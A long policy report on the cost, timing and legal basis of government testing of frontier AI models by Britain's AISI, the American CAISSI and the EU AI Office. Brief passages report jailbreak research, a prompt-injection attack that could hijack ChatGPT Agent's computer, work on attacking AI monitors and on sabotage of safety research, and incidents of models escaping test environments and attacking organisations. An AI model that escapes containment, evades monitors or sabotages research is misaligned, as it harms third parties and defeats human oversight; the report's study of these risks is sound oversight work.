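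Three cuts of 41% in a year would lower the price by 79%, within the range that the fitted exponents require. But it would be unwise to count on such cuts, because Willison also reported that Google was due to double the price of its two leading Gemini 4 models on 1 December.

### The price of a whole suite

AISI's March figures give a rough price for a complete test. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Many runs stop early because the model succeeds, so the average run probably used far fewer tokens than the limit.

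A suite of 71 tasks with five attempts at each requires 355 runs. Multiplying the cost per run by 20 gives an estimate of the cost at one billion tokens, assuming models use the larger budget as fully as they used the smaller one. The last column below is for a hypothetical institute that tests 20 model versions a year.

| Token limit and cost per run | One model, 355 runs | 20 model versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
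| 50 million, average of $10 | $3,550 | $71,000 |
| 50 million, maximum of $60 | $21,300 | $426,000 |
| 1 billion, average of $200 | $71,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1 billion, maximum of $1,200 | $426,000 | $8.5 million |

The best models can already solve AISI's present hacking tasks with far fewer than a billion tokens. The lower half of the table gives the cost of a future suite of the same size whose tasks would take a person weeks.

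Some existing long tests provide a check on the estimate. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models have to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a set of bioinformatics tools, work that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. One run on a larger program cost $2,600. Epoch AI's standard version has 30 tasks with three attempts at each, so testing a model would cost about $23,000 if each attempt cost $251, and about $234,000 if each cost $2,600.

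Private testers spend comparable sums. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ran its main set of tests on 14 of them. The cost ranged from $1,336 for a small Qwen model to $13,129 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to a chart from the company that Willison reproduced.

At 50 million tokens, people cost far more than computing. The Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee comes to $175 an hour. If specialists spent three hours on each of the 355 transcripts, the reading would cost about $186,000, more than 50 times the average bill for tokens. They might read only a sample, but reading even a tenth of the transcripts would cost five times as much as producing all of them. These estimates exclude the cost of the engineers who build the tasks and the experts who are timed doing them.

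At a billion tokens, computing could become a major expense, at least for a small institute. The $8.5 million in the table is about 11% of AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million, but 85% of the $10 million that Congress appropriated for the American centre in 2026. The Institute for Progress sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which even for its larger version of CAISSI is $5.7 million, less than the $8.5 million in the table. That $8.5 million also covers only one area of risk, and an institute would have to pay separately for equally large suites in biology, chemistry and autonomy.

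Money does less to shorten a run. An evaluator can start hundreds of runs at once, but each step in a run depends on the step before. The $2,600 MirrorCode run took 19 days. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, which would cut 19 days to nearly eight at best. If a developer gives a public body a week with an unreleased model, the body can't finish a test this long, whatever its budget.

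### Public computers, credits and the developers' advantage

Britain gives AISI more computing power than its cash budget suggests. AISI has priority access to national computers, and the government values the whole programme, not just AISI's share, at more than £1.5 billion. The best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models.

Academic, business and public-sector projects also apply for time on the same machine through competitive calls, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Companies backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme have dedicated access. In 2025 the government committed to expanding national computing capacity twenty-fold over five years. That is a doubling every 14 months, or about 1.8-fold growth a year, compared with the 3.5- to 5.9-fold growth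 in tokens that the longer tests would need.

A supercomputer is also little help in testing a closed model. AISI would need the weights to run GPT-6.2 Astra on Isambard-AI, and developers guard those closely. It has to run its tests through the developer's service, within the developer's token limit. National supercomputers are useful for testing open-weight models, running AI monitors that read transcripts, and researching safeguards.

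Free credits would cover the cost of testing closed models. The OpenAI and Anthropic credits for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, worth up to £200 million, would pay for more than 3,700 runs of the billion-token suite at the average price, but they are not for AISI. AISI's published cost figures do not show who paid for the tokens. A developer that pays for the tokens can also decide when to stop supplying them, so a public body that relies on free access needs a written guarantee of how many it can use.

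Developers run their own models at cost and don't have to ask anyone for a larger allowance. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one reasoning test of its o3 model in 2024, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The most expensive year of testing in the table cost $8.5 million, about a thousandth of 1% of the £500 billion that the leading companies were expected to spend on AI in 2026.

A public body could still afford to run the same suite once, but it would struggle to repeat it as often as a developer can. Elicitation requires many variations of each test, and a developer can also test many versions of a model during training. At the average price, running fifty variations of the billion-token suite on a single model would cost about $3.6 million. An institute can reduce this cost by trying most variations on only a few tasks, but it may then miss a combination that works only on the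 hardest tasks.

### Tests that need more than tokens

Some evaluations need GPUs as well as tokens. To find out whether someone could train away a model's refusals, or train it to be better at a dangerous task, an evaluator has to do the training. With an open-weight model, this means loading the entire model onto a group of GPUs and repeating the training with different data. With a closed model, the evaluator depends on the developer's machines and permission.

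Tests of AI research have a similar cost, because the agent needs GPUs for its own experiments. Anthropic's study of automated researchers included 1,601 attempts at about half an hour of training each, which would come to roughly 800 hours of training, on top of the model fees. AISI's work on whether agents can re-create specialised biological AI tools has the same problem, because an agent may have to train its version of a tool to show that it works.

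Suppose a test suite has 20 research tasks with five attempts at each, and every attempt uses eight GPUs for three days. The total is 57,600 GPU-hours. All of Isambard-AI could supply that in under 11 hours, but an institute with 1% of the machine would need 44 days. Limited computing power could therefore delay a public evaluator running a test this large, especially in a country without a national supercomputer.

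MirrorCode needs no such hardware, but Epoch AI's runs of the standard version allow 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. That token budget is 200 times the one in AISI's large hacking study. Researchers with less money have to limit the number of tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agents on only 14 problems because of its computing budget. With five sessions per agent on each problem and 100 million tokens per session, it still planned for 28 billion tokens in all.

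### Stopping early and forecasting from cheap runs

In trials with ten planned attempts at each question, AISI's optstop program cut at least 57% of the runs. A 57% cut leaves an average of 4.3 attempts per question, close to the five that AISI already uses for its hacking tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* acknowledges that the savings depend on the design of the evaluation. They would probably be much smaller for a suite with only five planned attempts. AISI points out that avoiding even a few runs is worthwhile when each is long and expensive.

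Evaluators can also stop individual runs that have no chance of success. McFadyen and colleagues used another AI model to end a run when the tested model had submitted essentially the same answer three times. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, this stopped at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs before they used up their tokens. The saving was smaller on TerminalBench, where models kept trying new things for longer.

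Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $600 and two succeed, each success costs $300. The cost per success is high when the budget for each attempt is very small, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again when the budget is very large, because failing runs continue for longer. The budget with the lowest cost per success indicates what an attacker with limited money might spend. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs to test larger budgets too, since a government with a valuable target might pay ten times as much for one success.

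Forecasting could save more. AISI found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the token budget. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would succeed about 53% of the time with a billion tokens, and the evaluator could estimate this without paying for any billion-token runs.

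A forecast from the early part of a run could be too high, because the line may not stay straight. *When Agents Slow Down* reports that gains were at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens and tended to tail off. The forecast could also be too low. On The Last Ones, every run with 10 million tokens would have ended without a full completion, so a forecast based only on full completions would stay at zero. Partial credit for completed steps would let the forecaster measure progress before the first full completion.

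Tests with a small token limit can even rank two models in the wrong order. In experiments reported in *Budget Internalization* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens scored 34.8 points higher than the original model when tested at that limit, but 30.2 points lower when allowed 64,000. It had learned to finish early, and used about 5,000 tokens on average at the higher limit, compared with 27,000 for the original. The study does not show that frontier models, which are far larger, behave this way, but an outside evaluator rarely knows what limits a developer used in training.

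AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which spending more no longer helps a model complete harder tasks. Until those methods are reliable, an evaluator could run the whole suite cheaply and check the forecast with more expensive runs on a few of the hardest tasks. Five attempts at each of ten tasks with a billion tokens would cost about $10,000 at the average price, a seventh of the full suite's cost.

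## Access to models and the delay before public results

More money for longer tests doesn't help a public body that can't get access to the model. AISI and CAISSI (still called CAISI in July 2026) both need a developer's permission to test a closed model before its release. When developers cooperated in 2026, AISI published its first results within about two weeks of release, in the cases where the dates are known. That delay is short compared with the 4.7 months it takes for the length of hacking tasks AI can complete to double. But the arrangement was easy to interrupt. In June the White House stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments, and in September it asked companies to withhold new models from AISI.

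### From release to first report

The delay starts when a developer's model first has a capability, a date companies rarely disclose. For most models, outsiders can measure only the last part of the delay, from the model's release to a public body's first report.

| Model | Release | First report by a public body | Delay | Did testing begin before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024, AISI and the US institute | 28 days | Yes |
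| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024, AISI and the US institute | 13 days | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025, CAISSI | 40 days | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025, AISI (alignment) | 2 days | Yes, on a pre-release version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (announcement) | 13 April 2026, AISI (cyber) | 6 days | Almost certainly |
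| GPT-5.5 | By 24 April 2026 | Between 28 April and 5 May 2026, AISI (cyber) | About 4 to 12 days | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | By 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, AISI and CAISSI (cyber) | Not known | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026, AISI (supply-chain attacks) | Not known | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | No dedicated AISI report by 26 October | More than 34 days | Not by AISI |
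| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 (system card) | Early December 2026, AISI (cyber) | About 14 days | Not disclosed |

Some entries in AISI's list of publications are undated, but the list is in date order, so the entries on either side date the Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 reports to within a few days.

A two-week delay does little harm by itself. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 7% in two weeks. An evaluator who sets a small token budget can understate a model's time horizon by about a year of progress, so an extra week of thorough testing is usually worth more than publishing earlier, unless defenders need the warning immediately.

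The report on DeepSeek V3.1 took the longest to appear, although CAISI could download the model freely. Open weights let evaluators test a model without permission, but only once it is released. By the time they publish their results, anyone else may have the model too.

The table also leaves out every model whose results stayed private, and for those models the public delay is open-ended. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but its list contains no report on a named new model between o1 in December 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

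AISI and the developers do not usually disclose how many days the testers had access to a model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared six days after the model was announced. It covered hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, ten attempts at The Last Ones with up to 100 million, and the Cooling Tower range. By AISI's original timetable, even automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and writing, so the work probably began before the announcement. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable.

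A first report can go out of date within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI said the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in May.

### Weaknesses that developers had missed

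System cards are the best public evidence of what government testers add to a company's own work. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-release evaluations have found dozens in total. The companies' own teams had presumably missed most of them or underestimated how serious they were.

Some of AISI's findings apply to more than one company. In February 2026 it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to produce "universal" jailbreaks, each of which gets around a model's safeguards for many different requests. AISI says the technique works against the best-defended systems.

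CAISI has also found important weaknesses, although it is absent from the more recent cards. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with text that hijacks the model when it reads it. The attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Ordinary security testing could easily have missed the attack, because finding it required people who understood both conventional hacking and language models.

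Companies still do most of the testing described in their system cards. The table of contents in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists four of the company's own cyber tests, then tests by Irregular, CAISI and AISI. The sections on CAISI and AISI, the two public bodies, start on the same page, and the next topic starts on the following page. In Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, external testing takes up about two of the roughly 13 pages on autonomy. A reader can learn from such a card that a government tested the model, but probably not enough to judge how good the testing was.

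The cards also do not show how many weaknesses both sides found, which would help to estimate how many remain. Suppose a company finds 40 weaknesses and AISI finds 20, of which ten are the same. The company has found half of AISI's list, so it has probably found about half of everything there is to find. If A and B are the two counts and m is the overlap, the estimated total is

total = A × B / m = 40 × 20 / 10 = 80

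Together the two teams have found 50 of the 80, which leaves about 30. Ecologists use the same method to count animals when they cannot catch them all. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy weaknesses. Even so, a company could publish the three counts without revealing how any attack works, and the counts would help readers judge the value of AISI's testing.

### How voluntary access works

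CAISSI's relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from its time as the US AI Safety Institute. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. That month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing those three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to act on CAISSI's findings.

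President Trump soon afterwards signed an executive order that set out a longer testing period. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a voluntary framework under which companies may give the federal government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could hand over a model three days before release and still comply. Three days is enough for some automated tests, but AISI allows several weeks for full red-teaming and uplift studies.

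The order's stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. How officials carry out the order would determine whether evaluators could use the same 30 days to test for biological risks or deception.

Britain's AISI relies on similar goodwill. For a time it also had an agreement with the American institute, made in April 2024, to test models jointly and share access to them, which led to the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. AISI still tells prospective employees that it has pre-deployment access to models and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The second phrase may refer to safeguards and testing, since the leading companies do not tell the institute how they train their models.

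It is not unusual for outsiders to use a model before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before that model was released. AISI asks for more than most partners would need, including a version that does not refuse harmful requests, so its access carries greater security risks. But a company that can work with that many partners could presumably also give access to one or two government institutes if it wanted to.

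Congress has considered requiring some outside testing. As drafted, the Great American AI Act would have CAISSI license private organisations to audit frontier models. Every frontier company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. According to Transformer, the bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress, though legislators might advance parts of it separately.

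### The halt to American publication

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. CAISI could still test models and share its findings with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause was not simply a favour to the industry, since OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

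Governments have good reason to keep some results private, because a detailed account of a working attack helps attackers until someone fixes the weakness. AISI publishes scores and general conclusions but gives the details only to the developer and certain agencies. CAISI could have done the same, and temporarily delaying each report would have protected the sensitive material without stopping publication.

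The pause delayed CAISSI's public results indefinitely. The centre had still not resumed publication in November, five months later, and task lengths double in slightly less time than that. American agencies may have received results promptly throughout, but hospitals, software companies and other governments could not use unpublished findings in their planning.

Some of the centre's work still reached the public through Britain. After the American pause began, AISI published on its website its July assessment of Kimi K3, a joint evaluation with CAISSI. Either the pause did not cover joint work or officials made an exception for a Chinese model.

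### The 17-day loss of access

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The Financial Times had reported an earlier case, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised it with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

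The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official told Politico that these were American companies and that the White House had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, unless American agencies had finished with those models first. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gives a more practical reason, that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

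Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that in July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. So although AISI's agreements were with the developers, its access also depended on the American government.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the new position as permission, so companies may share models with AISI but do not have to.

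The usual figure for AISI's loss of access, 17 days, matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI probably lost access for longer, because the models released on 22 September had already missed its testing. If task lengths double every 4.7 months, they grow by less than 9% in 17 days. The timing of the loss did more damage than its duration, because three new models came out before AISI could find weaknesses for the companies to fix.

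AISI could still test the models after release, as any customer could. But customers normally get the version with safeguards on, which makes the model's underlying abilities harder to measure. AISI also continued to publish on GPT-6 Astra, a model it already had. Its own pause in high-risk cyber tests had begun on 28 July, so for nearly 11 weeks it lacked either its full range of tests or its normal access to new models.

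A similar loss could happen even if no one refuses AISI outright. If American agencies take the full 30 days before release and AISI has to wait for them to finish, it will receive the model on release day. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. It also recognises that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026. A company might then have to choose between obeying a British law and honouring a White House request. The law would strengthen AISI's position, but a company might respond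 by releasing its model later in Britain.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They propose that it help build a British industry of private evaluators and research new ways of verifying what AI systems do. This would give the institute useful work if its access were interrupted. But private evaluators would also need the developers' permission, so a larger industry would not by itself make unreleased models easier to test.

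### Models that companies use before release

Pre-deployment access usually means access before the public gets a model. The company's own staff may have used the model for weeks or months by then. The American framework counts its 30 days back from wider release, so the period never begins if a company keeps a model to itself.

Internal use mattered less when models only answered their developers' questions, because they could do little harm. Companies now also give models tasks to carry out. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge the results.

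An agent with that much access could damage systems or leak information even if the public never used it, and some of Claude's unintended actions on real websites happened during internal use. An agent could also produce subtly flawed safety research, and thieves could steal a powerful model before any outside body had examined it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment as a separate gap from the lack of powers to access models.

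Internal use also makes the real lag longer than the delays in the table. If public results describe a model L months behind the best one inside the company, and task lengths double every d months, the internal model's time horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before release, and AISI reports two weeks after release. L is then 3.5 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the internal model's horizon is 1.7 times the one AISI has reported. If the doubling time falls to three months, the factor rises to 2.2, even though AISI works just as fast as before. The AISI primer warns that automated research could speed up AI development in this way, beyond evaluators' ability to measure it.

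AISI does some work on companies' internal safeguards. According to its list of publications, in July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and in April it updated its method for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. These projects address the right risks, but they need the companies' consent and are not regular inspections. Companies can also redact what outside evaluators publish, as Anthropic has done.

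Internal development was a main subject of the letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November. In a passage Byrne printed, they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They considered how far this would go highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

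Those passages are about the pace of development and the limits of safety techniques, not AISI's budget or powers. Burnham made the proposals on access himself when he presented the letter to MPs. He wanted developers to disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. He also wanted independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and suggested they might work inside the companies.

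Experts placed inside a company could examine a model before the company set a release date. They could also see which systems its agents may use and whether anyone reads the monitors' alarms. AISI can't learn either from an ordinary test of the model. To be useful, these experts would need the right to see internal models and report problems without the company's approval, which a voluntary agreement might not give them. Placing two people at each of five companies would also take up a tenth of AISI's technical staff.

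## The EU's AI Office and national market surveillance authorities

The European Commission's AI Office can now demand the kind of access that AISI has to ask developers for. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to require developers to let it do almost everything their own employees can do with a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. In its first four months with these powers, the office sent written questions but announced no evaluation of a model. It had 145 staff in July, about half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The national market surveillance authorities are further behind, but most of their work requires much less expertise in frontier AI.

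### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

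| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | First requests on 24 August, more in the autumn |
| 92 | Evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access | None announced |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

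The office would normally use these powers in sequence (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It asks for information first. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Before requesting access or ordering measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action.

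The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules on access. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and a deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for the model, which matters because a single long run can take days. Access may cover the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the Commission's tests. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers did.

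If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that a company has broken the Act.

A fine takes longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first cases within months of those rules taking effect, but that none led to a fine in the first year. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a fine would probably concern a model the company had already replaced. Interim measures and binding promises are more useful for keeping up with new models.

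The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That exception hardly affects frontier evaluation, because the leading models of late 2026 are all newer.

### The first requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve. Developers must also notify the Commission once they realise that a model they are building will count among the most advanced. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before its release without a voluntary agreement, but the notification doesn't show what the model can do.

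The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

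Requests like these could fill some gaps in what outsiders know about the lag. The office could ask when a model first passed the company's own tests for a dangerous ability, how long employees used it before release and how many tokens each test run allowed. It could learn this without running a test itself. The companies would probably insist on confidentiality, but the office might still be able to publish averages.

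The office also has to be able to check what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the results of the companies' own evaluations. That would require the elicitation skills that AISI has spent three years building. The office's new whistleblower tool provides a simpler, partial check by letting people who work with developers securely report possible violations.

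Two incidents in the summer gave the Commission its first difficult case. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

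By mid-October the office had sent both companies requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

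In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that might open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, the office had held its powers for four months, nearly long enough for task lengths to double on AISI's trend.

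Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. But Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who argue that the companies may have failed in their duty to assess risks, even if the failure happened during internal research. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission will have little authority over a model during the months when only the company has it, which is when public evaluators know least about it.

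The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports both this threat and an appeal from researchers and civil society groups to use the new powers early. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who helped organise the appeal, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

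### How many people enforce the Act

Published staff totals for the AI Office range from 85 to 145, mainly because they come from different dates. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave "more than 125" in May 2026, a figure the office was already using in autumn 2025. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives no total. The most detailed figures come from a Commission official who spoke to Soares in July 2026.

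| Date | Total staff | Staff on the AI Act or AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 140 planned | No figure |
| Early 2025 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | No figure |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance |

The plan for 140 people comes from Eunews (2024), the figure of 85 from an opinion article in European Business Review, and the mid-2025 figure from data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen gave the June 2026 numbers in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. She added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. A few departures or a different way of counting could explain the difference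 between "over 40" and 38 a month later.

The total overstates the office's capacity to evaluate models, because four of its six units work on subjects such as robotics, health and helping businesses adopt AI. The safety unit is most comparable with AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff. The office grew from 85 to 145 staff in about 17 months, a doubling time of roughly 22 months, compared with 13 for AISI's technical staff.

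The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more employees, the same number as already work in the safety unit. It estimated that its new tasks would need 53 full-time posts and that it could move 15 existing staff to them. These estimates are in the financial statement, published by the Council of the EU, that is attached to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

Those new tasks mostly concern finished AI systems. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office takes over supervision of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Its staff will have to examine training data, supervise tests, handle complaints and sometimes read source code, so the 38 posts do not simply double the team that studies frontier models.

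The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts during 2027 in the office's two enforcement units, including posts for specialists who build and run model evaluations. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will grow from about 72 people to 112. Funding for the posts depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing and budget inadequate. It recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. To reach 160 by the end of 2030, staff would have to double about every 26 months starting from the safety unit's 38 people, or every 46 months starting from both enforcement units. Both rates are modest, and slower than the office's overall growth since early 2025. If the office had to supervise ten developers, 160 people would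 give it 16 for each, compared with about seven now.

In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Office's compliance and safety units should have more staff, at least 200 between them.

### Contracts, nationality and pay

The new jobs are contract posts in two grades, function group III for paralegals and function group IV for technologists, lawyers and operations specialists. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years. A specialist who starts in January 2027 would finish the first contract a month after the rules on many high-risk systems take effect.

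Candidates had to express interest by 8 September 2026 for jobs that begin in 2027, so even the first recruits will wait almost four months after the deadline. Candidates are entered in a database, and the best matches may take the EU's standard tests for contract staff or attend an interview. They must be EU citizens and know a second official EU language. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. There was also political pressure to balance nationalities. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and at least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

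Job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. These salaries are competitive with universities but far below what AI companies pay, and the top of the range is below the top of AISI's. The Omnibus financial statement budgets €4.9 million for 48 contract staff in 2027, or about €101,000 each. That figure is the cost to the Commission, not take-home pay, so the new posts will probably not change how EU pay compares with other employers'.

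Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, which involves helping to direct the testing of models, closed in December 2024. The Commission announced at the end of July 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. On AISI's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would have doubled four times over those 19 months. The safety unit also had no head when Transformer wrote about it in autumn 2025.

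The office has nevertheless attracted people with the right experience. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. A group this small can design a good evaluation or supervise a contractor, but it can't test every new model from the leading developers.

### Borrowing expertise

The AI Office can partly make up for slow hiring by appointing outsiders. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who first met shortly before enforcement began. By November it had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. The office can pay panel members for particular tasks, and can appoint them to evaluate a model without another selection procedure.

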